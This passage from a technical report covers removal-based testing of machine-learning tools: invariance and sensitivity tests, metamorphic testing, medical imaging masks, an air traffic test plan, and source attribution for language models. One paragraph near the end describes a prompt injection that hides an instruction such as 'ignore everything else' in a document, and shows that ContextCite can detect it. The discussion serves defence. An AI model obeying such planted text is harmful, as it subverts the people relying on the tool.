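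Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help people notice a faulty model. They planted misleading cues in the training data, such as a hospital's tag on X-rays of children below a certain stage of development. To check whether a model relied on a cue, they added the cue to images the model had assigned to other classes. They counted a model as faulty if adding the cue switched its prediction to the cue's class more than 85% of the time, and as sound if each planted cue did so less than 10% of the time.

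The 200 participants reviewed a dog-breed classifier and rated how likely they were to recommend it, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Some received a warning about possible misleading cues. Each saw the predictions, either alone or with one of three types of explanation: SmoothGrad, which produces a heat map; TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a named concept such as stripes; or a list of influential training pictures. The table gives the median ratings.

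| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

No group clearly rejected the faulty model without a warning, and only the TCAV group did after one. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods was effective for people who didn't know what to look for. The ratings are a little more favourable to the methods than this conclusion. People with heat maps or TCAV gave the faulty model a median rating of 3 and the sound one a 4, while those without explanations gave both a 4. But a median of 3 means that many reviewers would not have stopped a faulty model from going into use.

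The heat maps also highlighted the tag for models that ignored it, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence that a model uses it. On hand X-rays, Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, using a measure of visual similarity on which 1 means identical. Four heat-map methods scored from 0.65 to 0.81 for faulty models and from 0.46 to 0.61 for sound models that ignored the tag.

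None of these explanations came from removing inputs, so the results don't carry over directly. Adebayo and colleagues did decide which models were faulty with a closely related method, in which they added the cue and ran the model again. That test works only if someone already suspects the cue. Removing every aircraft in turn has the advantage that nobody needs to suspect a particular one, but it can't reveal reliance on something that isn't a separate entity. One of the planted cues, a blurred background, was of this kind, and the heat maps and TCAV struggled with it even when the researchers knew it was there.

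*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations may reveal unknown cues. It proposes a way to compare how well all types of explanation do this. A measurable trace of a cue in an explanation is encouraging, but only a study with reviewers can show whether people would notice it.

More recent work has mostly tested methods rather than people. *Hide and Seek* (2026) trained image classifiers with a planted shortcut at eleven rates from 0% to 100%, and scored real concepts by hiding them. The scores correlated with the models' measured reliance on those concepts, at 0.85 for pictures of faces and 0.82 for everyday scenes. This supports removal as a way to detect a shift towards a shortcut. However, the correlations are across eleven models and use averages over many pictures, so they don't show whether someone looking at one model's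 scores would notice a problem.

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) introduces a larger testbed of 130 models deliberately built to rely on particular cues. It covers 18 types of reliance, including on colour, background and demographic cues, and the strength of each can be adjusted. The testbed is meant for evaluating automated methods, but researchers could also use such models to test human reviewers.

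An air traffic service could do the same before relying on its controllers' reviews. The developer would train some copies of the workload model to depend on a harmless attribute, such as engine type, and confirm the dependence by changing that attribute and rerunning the model. Controllers would then use the removal scores to review sound and faulty copies without knowing which are faulty. Suppose they reject 14 of 20 faulty copies and 8 of 20 sound ones. Their 70% detection rate must then be judged against a 40% false alarm rate. A second group should review the same predictions without the scores. If that group rejects the same numbers of each, the scores have not helped the controllers find the fault.

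## Turning removals into pass-or-fail tests

Controllers can't review every scene again each time a developer retrains the tool. But once they have agreed that an aircraft doesn't matter, such as one already working with the next sector, a computer can remove it, run the model and check that the predicted number of clearances stays the same, without anyone needing to know the correct number.

### Invariance and sensitivity

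An invariance test removes something irrelevant and requires the output to stay the same within a tolerance τ:

|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without *R*)| ≤ τ,

where *R* is the entity or group that the analyst removes. A sensitivity test removes something relevant and requires the output to move in a stated direction by at least a minimum amount δ. If the removal should lower the output, the condition is

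*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without *i*) ≥ δ.

In the invented three-aircraft scene, C is clear of the conflict between A and B, so removing C should leave the predictions for A and B unchanged. The total should fall by one, because C needs a routine clearance of its own. To test whether the total stays the same, the analyst needs to remove an aircraft that requires no instructions.

A sensitivity test for A could require the prediction to fall by at least 2 when A is removed. A model that takes the conflict into account passes, because its prediction falls from 5 to 2. The crude model that just counts aircraft fails, because its prediction falls by only 1.7.

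A suite needs both invariance and sensitivity tests, because a model that always predicts five clearances passes every invariance test, and a model whose output changes too much after any removal can pass most sensitivity tests.

### Metamorphic testing

Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing, which *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (2026) traces to work published in 1998. A metamorphic relation is a property that links a correct program's outputs for two or more inputs. For example, the sine of 1.3 equals the sine of π − 1.3, so a program that returns clearly different values for the two has a bug, even if the tester doesn't know the correct value. Testers use such relations when they can't easily tell whether a single output is right, which is called the test oracle problem.

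Driving software has this problem because nobody can write down the correct behaviour for every street. In 2018, testers tried a metamorphic relation on Apollo, Baidu's driving software. They added random points to laser scans, outside the drivable area. These points should never make an obstacle on the road disappear. With ten extra points, in scans that normally contained more than 100,000, the software found fewer obstacles than before in 2.7% of 1,000 scans. With 1,000 extra points, it did so in 33.5%. The true rates may be higher, because the testers only counted obstacles and would have missed cases where a real one vanished and a false one appeared.

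Good relations are hard to write. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) includes one that says a car should slow down if a tester adds a pedestrian in front of it. Another says the car's steering should stay the same if the tester adds other road users while it is avoiding an obstacle. The second relation is wrong whenever one of the new road users stands where the car is about to go. *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (2025) uses a more precise relation for object-detection software, which is that inserting an object should add it to the list of detections and change nothing else, but this also fails if the new object hides an old one.

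*Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases* (2024) describes finding effective relations automatically as an open problem that requires deep knowledge of the field. *AutoMT* (2025) uses language models to derive relations from traffic rules, and three experts rated whether each relation matched its rule. That check is sensible, but a relation can pass it and still give the wrong expectation in a scene the rule doesn't cover.

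*Metamorphic Testing of a Deep Learning based Forecaster* (2019) used 19 relations to test a forecasting application and exposed 8 issues that the usual training and validation had missed. The researchers also planted 44 bugs in a copy of the program. The relations caught 29 of them and missed 15.

### Deleting irrelevant road users

Roelofs and colleagues say their study is the first to test the robustness of path predictors with input changes based on human labels. They used the validation part of the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which contains traffic scenes recorded from self-driving cars. Five people labelled each 20-second segment, marking every vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian that influenced the self-driving car at any time. A road user counted as relevant if even one person marked it, and the labellers were asked to include doubtful cases.

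On average, 13% of the road users in a scene were relevant. All five people agreed on most of these, but 24% were marked by only one person. Relevant road users were 28 m from the car on average, compared with 49 m for road users in general.

Counting any road user that at least one person marked as relevant suits an invariance test, because a sound model would fail the test if it reacted to a relevant road user that had been grouped with the irrelevant ones. A sensitivity test should use only the road users that all five people marked, because it makes little sense to demand a reaction to one that four of the five considered irrelevant.

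Roelofs and colleagues deleted all irrelevant road users from each scene and reran three predictors. Each predictor gives six possible paths for the self-driving car, and the error is again the average distance in metres between the real path and the closest of the six.

| Model | Error, intact scenes | Error after deletion | Average size of change | Change relative to original error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
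| MultiPath++ | 0.376 | 0.395 | 0.141 | 37.5% |
| SceneTransformer | 0.250 | 0.265 | 0.067 | 26.8% |
| Wayformer | 0.393 | 0.406 | 0.101 | 25.7% |

For three further versions, which also learned to predict other road users' paths, the figure in the last column ranged from 25% to 38%. These percentages count changes in error in both directions, so they are larger than the rise in average error, which was only 3% to 6% for the models in the table. For MultiPath++, scenes that got worse added 0.080 m to the average error and scenes that got better took away 0.061 m. The net rise was 0.019 m, although the error typically changed by much more. An analyst who compared only the two averages would have concluded that the deletions hardly mattered.

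MultiPath++'s error fell in 43% of scenes. These scenes also count as failures, because the model reacted to road users that should have made no difference.

Averaged over all the models, the size of the change depended on what the researchers deleted:

| Deleted road users | Average size of change in error (m) |
|---|---|
| All relevant | 0.145 |
| All irrelevant | 0.131 |
| As many irrelevant as there are relevant | 0.051 |
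| All stationary | 0.089 |

Deleting all the irrelevant road users changed the error almost as much as deleting all the relevant ones, but there were several times as many irrelevant ones. Deleting relevant road users changed the error nearly three times as much as deleting the same number of irrelevant ones. The models therefore distinguished between the two groups to some extent.

An average change can't distinguish many trivial failures from a few serious ones. In most scenes, the error changed by 0.1 m or less, but in a few it changed by more than 1 m, sometimes by as much as 8 m. In one example, SceneTransformer no longer predicted the right turn that the car made. For a pass-or-fail test, an analyst would set a tolerance, such as 0.5 m, and report the share of scenes where the change exceeds it.

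Some of the predictions after deletion broke the rules of the road, so Roelofs and colleagues suggest that the models infer where the road goes from other vehicles instead of from the map. They also suggest that scenes with few road users may be rare in the training data. If so, some of the failures occur because the altered scenes are unusually empty, and the models may depend less on any particular irrelevant road user than they appear to.

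### Training with deletions

Roelofs and colleagues also tried deleting road users at random during training:

| Training | Error, intact scenes | Average size of change |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.900 | 0.226 |
| Randomly dropping other road users | 0.948 | 0.209 |
| Randomly dropping stationary ones only | 0.819 | 0.183 |

Dropping only stationary road users worked best, reducing both the error and the sensitivity to deletions. Dropping both moving and stationary road users made the model less accurate on intact scenes. One likely reason is that this more often removed relevant road users while leaving the path the model had to predict unchanged. Some stationary road users are relevant too, such as a broken-down lorry in the car's lane, but most are parked out of the way.

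In a separate experiment, training with irrelevant road users deleted, as judged by labellers, reduced the average change from 0.150 m to 0.138 m. Training with deletions helped, but about four fifths of the sensitivity remained even in the best case. Training on more data also made the models less sensitive.

### Checking the labels in simulation

The labels record opinions about influence, because nobody can replay a real street scene with one pedestrian removed. Rahimi, Luan and colleagues (2023) criticised the labels on two grounds in *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer*.

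One problem is indirect influence. An elderly pedestrian may make another pedestrian step aside, which in turn makes the target slow down. Roelofs and colleagues told their labellers not to follow such chains, so in a queue of five cars, labellers were meant to mark only the car directly ahead. But if the first car brakes, a good predictor should use that information, because the others will soon brake too. Deleting the first car could then rightly change the prediction, but the test would count this as a failure.

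The other criticism is that people judged road users one by one, while the test removed them together. Redundant road users may matter only as a group. In simulated crowds, Rahimi and colleagues found that removing more than two individually irrelevant neighbours often changed the target's path. A model may therefore be right to change its prediction when such a group is removed.

To find each neighbour's true effect on a target pedestrian, they simulated scenes with 8 to 18 pedestrians and ran each scene again with one neighbour missing. The true effect was the distance between the target's two simulated paths, and a model's error was the difference between its predicted effect and the true one. The average errors of six models ranged from 0.02 to 0.05 for irrelevant neighbours and from 0.33 to 0.72 for neighbours with a direct or indirect influence.

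Rahimi and colleagues see this as a counterargument to the earlier findings, since the models barely reacted to irrelevant neighbours. But a model that ignored everyone would also have an error close to zero for these neighbours. Simulated pedestrians in an open space also lack the regularities of real streets, such as parked cars that show where the road runs, so the models had fewer misleading cues to learn. A more useful result, which an invariance test could not have revealed, is that the strongest model they tested systematically underestimated the effect of relevant neighbours, particularly indirect ones.

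The results also suggest that training a model to rank neighbours by their simulated effect can improve its predictions. On basketball data, this reduced the error to 0.544 m, from 0.562 m with ordinary training. Adding simulated scenes with irrelevant neighbours removed raised the error slightly, to 0.569 m.

### Covering the lungs in chest X-rays

Pneumonia is a disease of the lungs, so covering the lungs in an X-ray should make it very hard to diagnose. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024), in *Mask of truth*, ran this sensitivity test on networks that detect five conditions. They trained the networks on intact images, then blacked out either the lungs or everything else. They measured the AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random image with the condition above a random image without it. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect network.

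For all five conditions, the networks did better on pictures with the lungs blacked out than on pictures with only the lungs visible. With only the lungs visible, the AUC was near or below 0.5 for three conditions, including pneumonia. When Sourget and colleagues enlarged the black area over the lungs, the AUC for pneumonia stayed above chance until they covered the whole picture.

The black areas may explain some of the poor results when only the lungs are visible, because these are convolutional networks, the type in which Jain and colleagues found strong missingness bias. But that bias is unlikely to explain why a network remains accurate when the lungs are covered. A better objection is that the lungs aren't the only relevant region. The heart remains visible when only the lungs are covered, so a network can still diagnose an enlarged heart correctly, and fluid around the lungs may extend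 past the mask. The expectation was partly wrong for those conditions, but pneumonia is a clearer failure.

A radiology resident also read a sample of the pictures. Where the lungs were missing, the resident found only 2 of 35 cases, one of which was an enlarged heart. The test had only one reader and a small sample, but it supports the suspicion that the networks used cues with no medical meaning. SHAP explanations suggested that one cue for an enlarged heart was a pacemaker. Such cues may not carry over to other hospitals. The AUC for fluid around the lungs was at least 0.85 on the original dataset and 0.72 on another, though other differences between the datasets may also have contributed.

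Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, had earlier found something similar in photographs of skin. They trained new classifiers on pictures in which a black box hid the lesion and covered about 70% of the picture. The classifiers still had a higher AUC than the 0.67 that 157 dermatologists had achieved on a different set of complete pictures. This shows that the dataset contains misleading cues, but not whether a classifier trained on complete pictures would use them.

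More recent studies have removed the whole image from questions that combine text and pictures. *MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 configurations of openly available models on six medical datasets. Accuracy was 62.6% with the image and 54.0% without it. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) found that when the images were removed from six medical and general tests, four leading models of 2025 kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average.

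Neither figure is a failure rate. Some questions can be answered from the text alone, and answering those correctly without the image is not a failure. Lucky guesses also inflate the share of accuracy that remains after the images are removed. If a model scores 50% with images on a test with five options per question, random guessing would score 20%, which is 40% of the original accuracy.

A proper sensitivity test needs questions that experts agree cannot be answered without the picture. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) selected 175 such questions. Without the pictures, the models still scored well above the 20% expected from guessing. The models may have memorised some questions or learned which diagnoses usually appear in such questions.

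Testers can also insert a disease instead of hiding one. *RoentMod* describes an image generator that adds a chosen disease to normal chest X-rays. Adding one disease also raised existing models' predictions for other diseases. Some of this increase could be reasonable because some diseases look alike, so an analyst would want radiologists to confirm that the altered X-rays show only the intended disease.

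### A test plan for an air traffic tool

Metamorphic testing has already been used in aviation. In *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations*, Adigun, Eisele and Felderer (2022) used one relation for single drones and another for several drones, and found weak spots in a collision-avoidance algorithm. A plan for a tool like Henderson and colleagues' workload model could use the following tests. The limits are measured in clearances, and their values are illustrative.

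| What the analyst removes | Requirement |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant aircraft that needs no instructions | Total changes by at most 0.5 |
| All such aircraft together | Total changes by at most 0.5 |
| An aircraft that needs only a routine clearance | Prediction for each other aircraft changes by at most 0.5 |
| An aircraft that clearly adds work | Total falls by at least 1 |
| Two conflicting aircraft, separately and then together | Interaction of at least 1 |

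The last test checks for the conflict between A and B. Their interaction in the three-aircraft scene is 2, but it would be zero in a model that scores each aircraft separately.

*Choosing scenarios.* The plan needs two separate sets of scenarios, both from days not used in training. The first set should be random, to estimate how often the tool fails, but it will contain few unusual situations. If something happens in one snapshot out of 500, there is a 55% chance that 300 random snapshots won't include it. The second set should therefore consist of rare and difficult cases that controllers have chosen, such as thunderstorms, emergencies, closed airspace and the busiest periods of the summer. Failures in this set can reveal serious faults, but they can't be used to estimate the failure rate in ordinary traffic.

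Controllers should record which aircraft are relevant before anyone runs the model, so that the team can't decide after a failed test that an aircraft was relevant after all. The invariance tests should use aircraft that no controller marked as relevant, and the sensitivity tests should use aircraft that every controller marked. The analyst should leave out aircraft the controllers disagree on, because they have no clear expected result, and report how many there were. Controllers should label the group in the group test separately, because aircraft that are irrelevant individually may matter together.

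The tolerance has to be larger than the random variation in a score and smaller than any difference that would affect a supervisor's decision. If the variation is too large for both conditions to hold, the analyst has to reduce it before testing, for example by averaging more runs.

A long list of tests or a scene with many entities needs a stricter threshold than the usual 95%. If the variation is normally distributed, keeping the chance of any false alarm in 300 tests to 5% requires a tolerance of about 3.8 standard deviations instead of 2. *Evaluating Human Trajectory Prediction with Metamorphic Testing* (2024) takes a related approach for a pedestrian model with random outputs. It compares whole distributions of predicted paths and counts a violation only when the distance between them is a statistically significant outlier.

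The number of runs per scenario should also be fixed beforehand. Rerunning only the failed tests would bias the results toward passing, because tests that passed by chance would not be rechecked.

The deliberately faulty copies suggested for checking controllers' reviews can also be used to check the test suite. If a faulty copy passes every test, the suite needs more tests.

The analyst can look for the cause of each failure with the same tests used for a mismatch with expert judgement. If other controllers who haven't seen the result reject the original label, the analyst can correct the expectation, but should record both the failure and the correction.

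If the developer then retrains the model on the failed scenes, passing them shows little except that the model has learned them. The developer can still use those scenes to check that an old fault hasn't returned, but needs new scenarios to estimate the new failure rate. The developer also has to rerun the rest of the suite on the retrained model, because even a change of random seed can alter which road users or aircraft a model relies on.

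### How many scenarios are enough

If a tool's true failure rate is *p*, its chance of passing all its tests in 300 independent, random scenarios is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. For *p* = 1%, that is 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049, so a tool that fails at least 1% of the time has less than a 5% chance of passing them all.

For *n* scenarios without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate with 95% confidence is the value of *p* for which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05:

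*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

| Independent scenarios, no failures | Upper limit on failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 91 | 3.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

With one failure in 300 scenarios, the limit rises to about 1.6%. An organisation that wants to allow one failure and still claim a failure rate below 1% needs 473 scenarios, and it must choose that number before testing starts.

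Each scenario counts once, no matter how many aircraft the analyst removes from it, and it fails if any of its tests fails. Counting each removal separately would treat 15 removals in each of 20 scenarios as 300 independent scenarios.

The same limit also doesn't apply to every kind of traffic. If a tenth of the 300 scenarios are busy, the tool has passed only 30 busy ones, and its failure rate in busy traffic could be as high as 9.5%. Showing that this rate is below 1% would take about 300 busy scenarios.

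Henderson and colleagues' snapshots come every three minutes, or 261 per day, so 300 consecutive ones cover little more than one day. Because neighbouring snapshots overlap heavily, a model that handles one correctly will probably handle the next correctly. If we roughly treat each hour of snapshots as one independent scenario, the 300 snapshots count as only 15, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 18% instead of 1%.

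On the same assumption, the week that Henderson and colleagues kept out of training provides 91 independent scenarios, one for each hour between 05:30 and 18:30 on each day. Passing all 91 would only show that the failure rate is below about 3.2%. Getting 300 scenarios would take 24 days of traffic that the model had never trained on. Even 24 days may be too few, because different hours of one day often share the same winds and route closures. If whole days are the independent units, the test would need 300 days.

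### What a pass leaves untested

Removing entities one at a time can miss a model's dependence on redundant ones. For example, if either of two departed aircraft is enough to make the model wrongly predict a busy period, removing only one won't change that prediction. Removing all the irrelevant aircraft together exposes this fault, but can miss effects that cancel each other out.

Removing inputs can't reveal that the model lacks one it needs. If the snapshots contain no weather data, the tool may pass every test and still fail to predict the extra work when aircraft turn to avoid a storm. Removing a relevant aircraft also doesn't test whether the tool detects missing data. Asadi and colleagues asked leading models about images without supplying any, and on average the models confidently described the absent images more than 60% of the time. An air traffic service could test for this by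 withholding part of a snapshot, such as all the exit levels, and requiring the tool to give a warning instead of a number.

A model can also use the right part of the input for the wrong reason. Sourget and colleagues' classifiers for glaucoma, an eye disease, did little better than chance when trained and tested on pictures without the optic disc, where doctors look for signs of it, as one would hope. But when the researchers slightly enlarged the visible area in the glaucoma pictures alone, a classifier given only the disc separated them perfectly from the healthy ones, even though the size of the disc by itself isn't a sign of glaucoma. To find such faults, the analyst has to change one property at a time, for example by lowering an aircraft's exit level instead of deleting the aircraft.

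The results also apply only to the kinds of situations in the test suite. Tests on daytime traffic from summer 2019 don't measure the failure rate for nights, winter timetables or redesigned routes.

Finally, these tests only measure differences between predictions. If a fault added ten clearances to every prediction, the differences would stay the same and the tool would still pass every test. Only a comparison with the clearances that controllers issued would reveal the error.

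## Applying the method to tools built on language models

A hospital might use a language model to answer questions about a patient's record, and an air traffic service might use one to summarise its incident log. Here the scenario is a text, and the entities are its sentences, documents or dated entries, which researchers call sources. Language models accept text of almost any length, so an analyst can easily delete a source. Measuring the effect is harder, because the output is also text and the analyst can't subtract one answer from another.

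### Scoring a generated answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives each possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. The usual leave-one-out score is the change in the logarithm of that probability:

score(*i*) = ln *p*(*R* | *Q*, *C*) − ln *p*(*R* | *Q*, *C* without *i*),

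where *R* is the original answer, *Q* the question and *C* the full set of sources. The model doesn't write a new answer. It only recalculates how probable the old one is. If removing a source halves the probability, the score is ln 2 ≈ 0.69, and if the probability falls to a hundredth, the score is 4.6. The calculation involves no random draws, so repeating it gives almost exactly the same number.

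The score depends on the exact wording of the answer. Suppose a tool writes "Prescribe azithromycin" with a probability of 0.6 and "Give azithromycin" nearly all the rest of the time. Removing an old letter that contains the word "prescribe" lowers the first probability to 0.1 and raises the second by the same amount. The letter scores ln 6 ≈ 1.8, although the advice hasn't changed.

An entry can also have a small score even when removing it causes a serious error. Suppose removing an entry lowers the probability of the correct dose from 0.55 to 0.45 and raises the probability of a dose ten times higher from 0.40 to 0.50. The entry scores only 0.2, but a tool that always gives the most probable answer now recommends the wrong dose.

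For a pass-or-fail test, it is better to generate a new answer without the source and compare its meaning with that of the original answer. Kang and colleagues mention automatic measures of text similarity as an alternative to log-probability, but these may score "5 mg" and "50 mg" as nearly identical. If only a few answers are possible, such as "refer" and "don't refer", the analyst can make the tool choose between them and measure the change in each option's probability.

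Analysts often want to score one statement in a longer answer. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) does this by calculating the statement's probability given the sources and everything the model wrote before it. This can hide the statement's dependence on a source. For example, an answer might begin "The patient is allergic to penicillin" and continue "so avoid amoxicillin". If the analyst removes the allergy entry from the sources but leaves the first part of the answer in place, the second part remains probable and the entry gets a low score. Scoring both parts together avoids this.

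### An allergy recorded twice

Suppose a patient's record has 128 entries. The allergy list and an old discharge letter both state that the patient is allergic to penicillin. The tool recommends azithromycin instead of amoxicillin, which is a type of penicillin.

| Entries removed | Probability of the original answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | |
| Allergy list | 0.90 | 0 |
| Discharge letter | 0.90 | 0 |
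| Both | 0.05 | ln(0.90/0.05) = 2.9 |

Someone who removed one entry at a time would conclude that the tool had ignored the allergy. This redundancy problem is likely to be common in medical records because staff copy facts from one note to the next. The analyst can search for "penicillin" and remove all matching entries together, but would miss an entry such as "rash after amoxicillin, 2015".

### Making leave-one-out cheaper

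Exact leave-one-out scores for this record take 129 runs. Doubling the length of a record roughly quadruples the computation, because there are twice as many runs and each processes twice as much text. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, combine four ways to reduce the cost:

- *Caching.* The model's calculations for the text before the removed source don't change, so the analyst can store and reuse them. In theory this halves the computation. In practice it made scoring about 1.6 times faster.
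- *Grouping.* The analyst removes whole paragraphs, keeps only the highest-scoring ones, and then scores the sentences in this shortened text.
- *A smaller model.* A small model from the same family calculates the probability of the large model's answer.
- *Pruning.* The small model selects the most promising sources, and the large model rescores only those.

These methods were tested on three collections of questions with accompanying texts, mainly using a version of Llama with 70 billion parameters. For each question, a statistical test identified the sources with unusually high exact scores, and each faster method was judged by how highly it ranked those sources. Scores from an 8-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.94 with the large model's, and those from a 1-billion-parameter model reached 0.88. Combining the methods made scoring more than 300 times faster and still matched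 the exact scores better than earlier methods did.

Caching is safe for validation because it changes the scores only by rounding errors. A smaller model is riskier, because it may not share a fault that the hospital needs to find in the large one. Liu and colleagues also found that their shortcuts reduced agreement with human labels of the important sentences less than they reduced agreement with the large model's exact scores. That is reassuring for finding useful passages, but it suggests that the shortcuts may lose information about whatever is peculiar to the model under test.

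Grouping is unreliable when sources are redundant. It assumes that a paragraph's score is close to the sum of its sentences' scores, and on one of the datasets the two correlated at 0.97. But in the allergy example, the two entries' individual scores add up to zero, while removing both entries together gives a score of 2.9. If the entries are in different groups, both groups may score zero and drop out. If only one group drops out, the remaining allergy entry gets a high score because its duplicate is no longer in the text.

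*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method whose number of runs doesn't grow with the number of sources. It gives each source a removal level from 0 (present) to 1 (removed), with values in between reducing the source's weight in the model's attention layers. One backward calculation through the network gives every source's slope, which is how fast the answer's log-probability starts to change as that source's removal level rises from 0. The slope can misjudge the effect of complete removal if it changes along the way, so the method estimates how the slopes change by moving all the removal levels together in random directions.

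If the successive corrections for these bends shrink quickly enough, a property the paper calls stability, the number of runs needed to keep every error to about ε grows in proportion to

√ln(1/ε)/ε.

Cutting the error to a tenth takes somewhat more than ten times as many runs. A longer record doesn't require more runs, but each run takes longer. Liaw and colleagues prove that no method with the same access to the model can do substantially better.

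The experiment was a proof of concept with a 1-billion-parameter model and 12 short passages, one of which contained the answer. The researchers scored that passage exactly and estimated the scores of the rest, and the corrections shrank as the theory requires. The paper acknowledges that exact scoring may be faster for so few passages. The experiment does not show whether stability holds for a long medical record. The method also needs access to the network's internal calculations, which a hospital that rents a model from a supplier may not have. It estimates leave-one-out scores, so even a perfect estimate would be zero for both allergy entries.

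### Fitting a simple model to random removals

ContextCite, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced, removes many sources at once:

1. Keep or delete each source at random, with equal probability, and calculate the probability *p* of the original answer.
2. Convert *p* to ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)], which can take any value, unlike a probability.
3. Repeat this for perhaps 32 to 256 random selections.
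4. Fit a weighted sum that predicts the converted value from which sources were present. Each source's weight is its score.

The fitting procedure, called the lasso, penalises large weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. It can therefore fit more weights than there are runs if only a few sources matter. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

ContextCite can detect the duplicated allergy. About half of the random selections that leave out the discharge letter also leave out the allergy list, and in those the answer's probability drops sharply. With plenty of runs and no penalty, each entry would get a weight of about 2.6. But a weighted sum can't represent that either entry is enough on its own, so it would predict that removing one lowers the answer's probability to 0.71, when it stays at 0.90.

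Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite with two small language models on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, two of questions and one of news summaries. They measured how far the answer's log-probability fell when they removed the one, three or five highest-scoring sources, and how well the scores predicted the effects of new random removals. With only 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat attention weights, two other low-compute methods and exact leave-one-out.

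Liu and colleagues, however, found that their own shortcuts gave results as good as ContextCite's with far less computation. The two comparisons judge methods by different standards. Liu and colleagues count a method as accurate if it reproduces the leave-one-out scores, so ContextCite would score lower for finding the duplicated allergy. Cohen-Wang and colleagues partly judge methods by how well they predict the effects of random removals, which is what ContextCite's weights are fitted to do. No method can beat exact leave-one-out at finding the single source whose removal has the largest effect, because leave-one-out measures that effect directly.

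ContextCite can also help detect attacks. If someone hides an instruction such as "ignore everything else" in a document the tool reads, and the attack works, the tool's answer depends heavily on that instruction. In tests with two kinds of attack, ContextCite gave the planted text the highest score more than 95% of the time. An organisation whose incident log includes text from outsiders could use these scores to choose which entries to inspect.

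### Finding combinations of sources

An answer may also require several sources together, such as one entry with a kidney test result and another with the dose limit for that result. SPEX and ProxySPEX, the interaction searches described earlier, look for such combinations. The table compares the number of runs for the 128-entry record. The figure for grouping is based on 16 groups of eight entries, of which the analyst keeps two.

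| Method | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact leave-one-out | 129 | Single scores |
| Leave-one-out with grouping | 34 | Approximate single scores |
| ContextCite | 32 to 256 | Weights averaged over random removals |
| ProxySPEX, at the budgets tested | 1,792 to 7,168 | Single scores and interactions |
| All singles and pairs | 8,257 | Exact single scores and pair interactions |
| SPEX | about 27,000 | Single scores and interactions |

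Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on questions for which people had labelled the sentences needed to answer them. It recovered more of the labelled sentences than two other interaction methods. In one 128-sentence text, the most important three-way interaction consisted of exactly the three labelled sentences. Butler and colleagues found that removing the sources ProxySPEX selected changed the output over 20% more than removing those selected by a lasso fit like ContextCite's.

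Interactions can also suggest why an answer is wrong. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people on the track. They asked whether it is true that one should not pull the lever, and the model wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave the largest negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a harmful interaction among four words: both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". This suggests that the model was responding to the familiar puzzle instead of the altered one, though the interaction alone doesn't prove it. This is a single example, but a medical tool could make the same mistake with a patient whose case resembles a textbook example except for one important detail.

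### Changing how a patient writes

Some influences on an answer aren't sources that an analyst can delete. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) made realistic changes to non-clinical features of patient messages. They found that these changes affected language models' treatment recommendations and could make them less accurate. They also examined how the effects differed by gender. Gourabathina told MIT News that developers often train and test these models on medical exam questions, but that people then use them for quite different tasks, such as judging how severe a case is.

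An invariance test can rewrite the input instead of removing part of it. In an invented example, a tool advises 300 of 1,000 patients to look after themselves at home, and 330 after an analyst adds typing errors to the messages. The net change is only 3 percentage points, but 15% of the recommendations could have changed, with 90 patients switched to home care and 60 switched away from it.

If the tool's answers vary from run to run, many of these 150 switches could be noise, so the analyst should rerun the unaltered messages and count how often the answers switch. But noise alone would produce about as many switches in each direction, and a split at least as uneven as 90 to 60 would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. The typing errors therefore probably push the tool towards home care, which is the more dangerous direction for a patient who needs treatment.

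Clinicians have to confirm that each change is medically irrelevant. A patient's sex doesn't matter for a sprained wrist, but it does for abdominal pain, which may be a sign of a pregnancy problem. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) provides patient descriptions with altered gender, style or format, for comparing models' treatment decisions with clinicians' decisions. This comparison is useful because clinicians may also respond to the way a patient writes.

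*Same Facts, Different Updates* asked four language models to divide a medical resource between two people, then repeated the case with one extra sentence about a patient. The models behaved differently depending on whether the conversation included their previous answer. To measure the effect of the sentence alone, an analyst should therefore start a new conversation for each version of the case.

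### Citations and stated reasons

Many tools cite documents to support their answers. Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish sources that support a statement from sources that caused the model to produce it. A cited source may support a statement even if the model produced it from what it learned in training.

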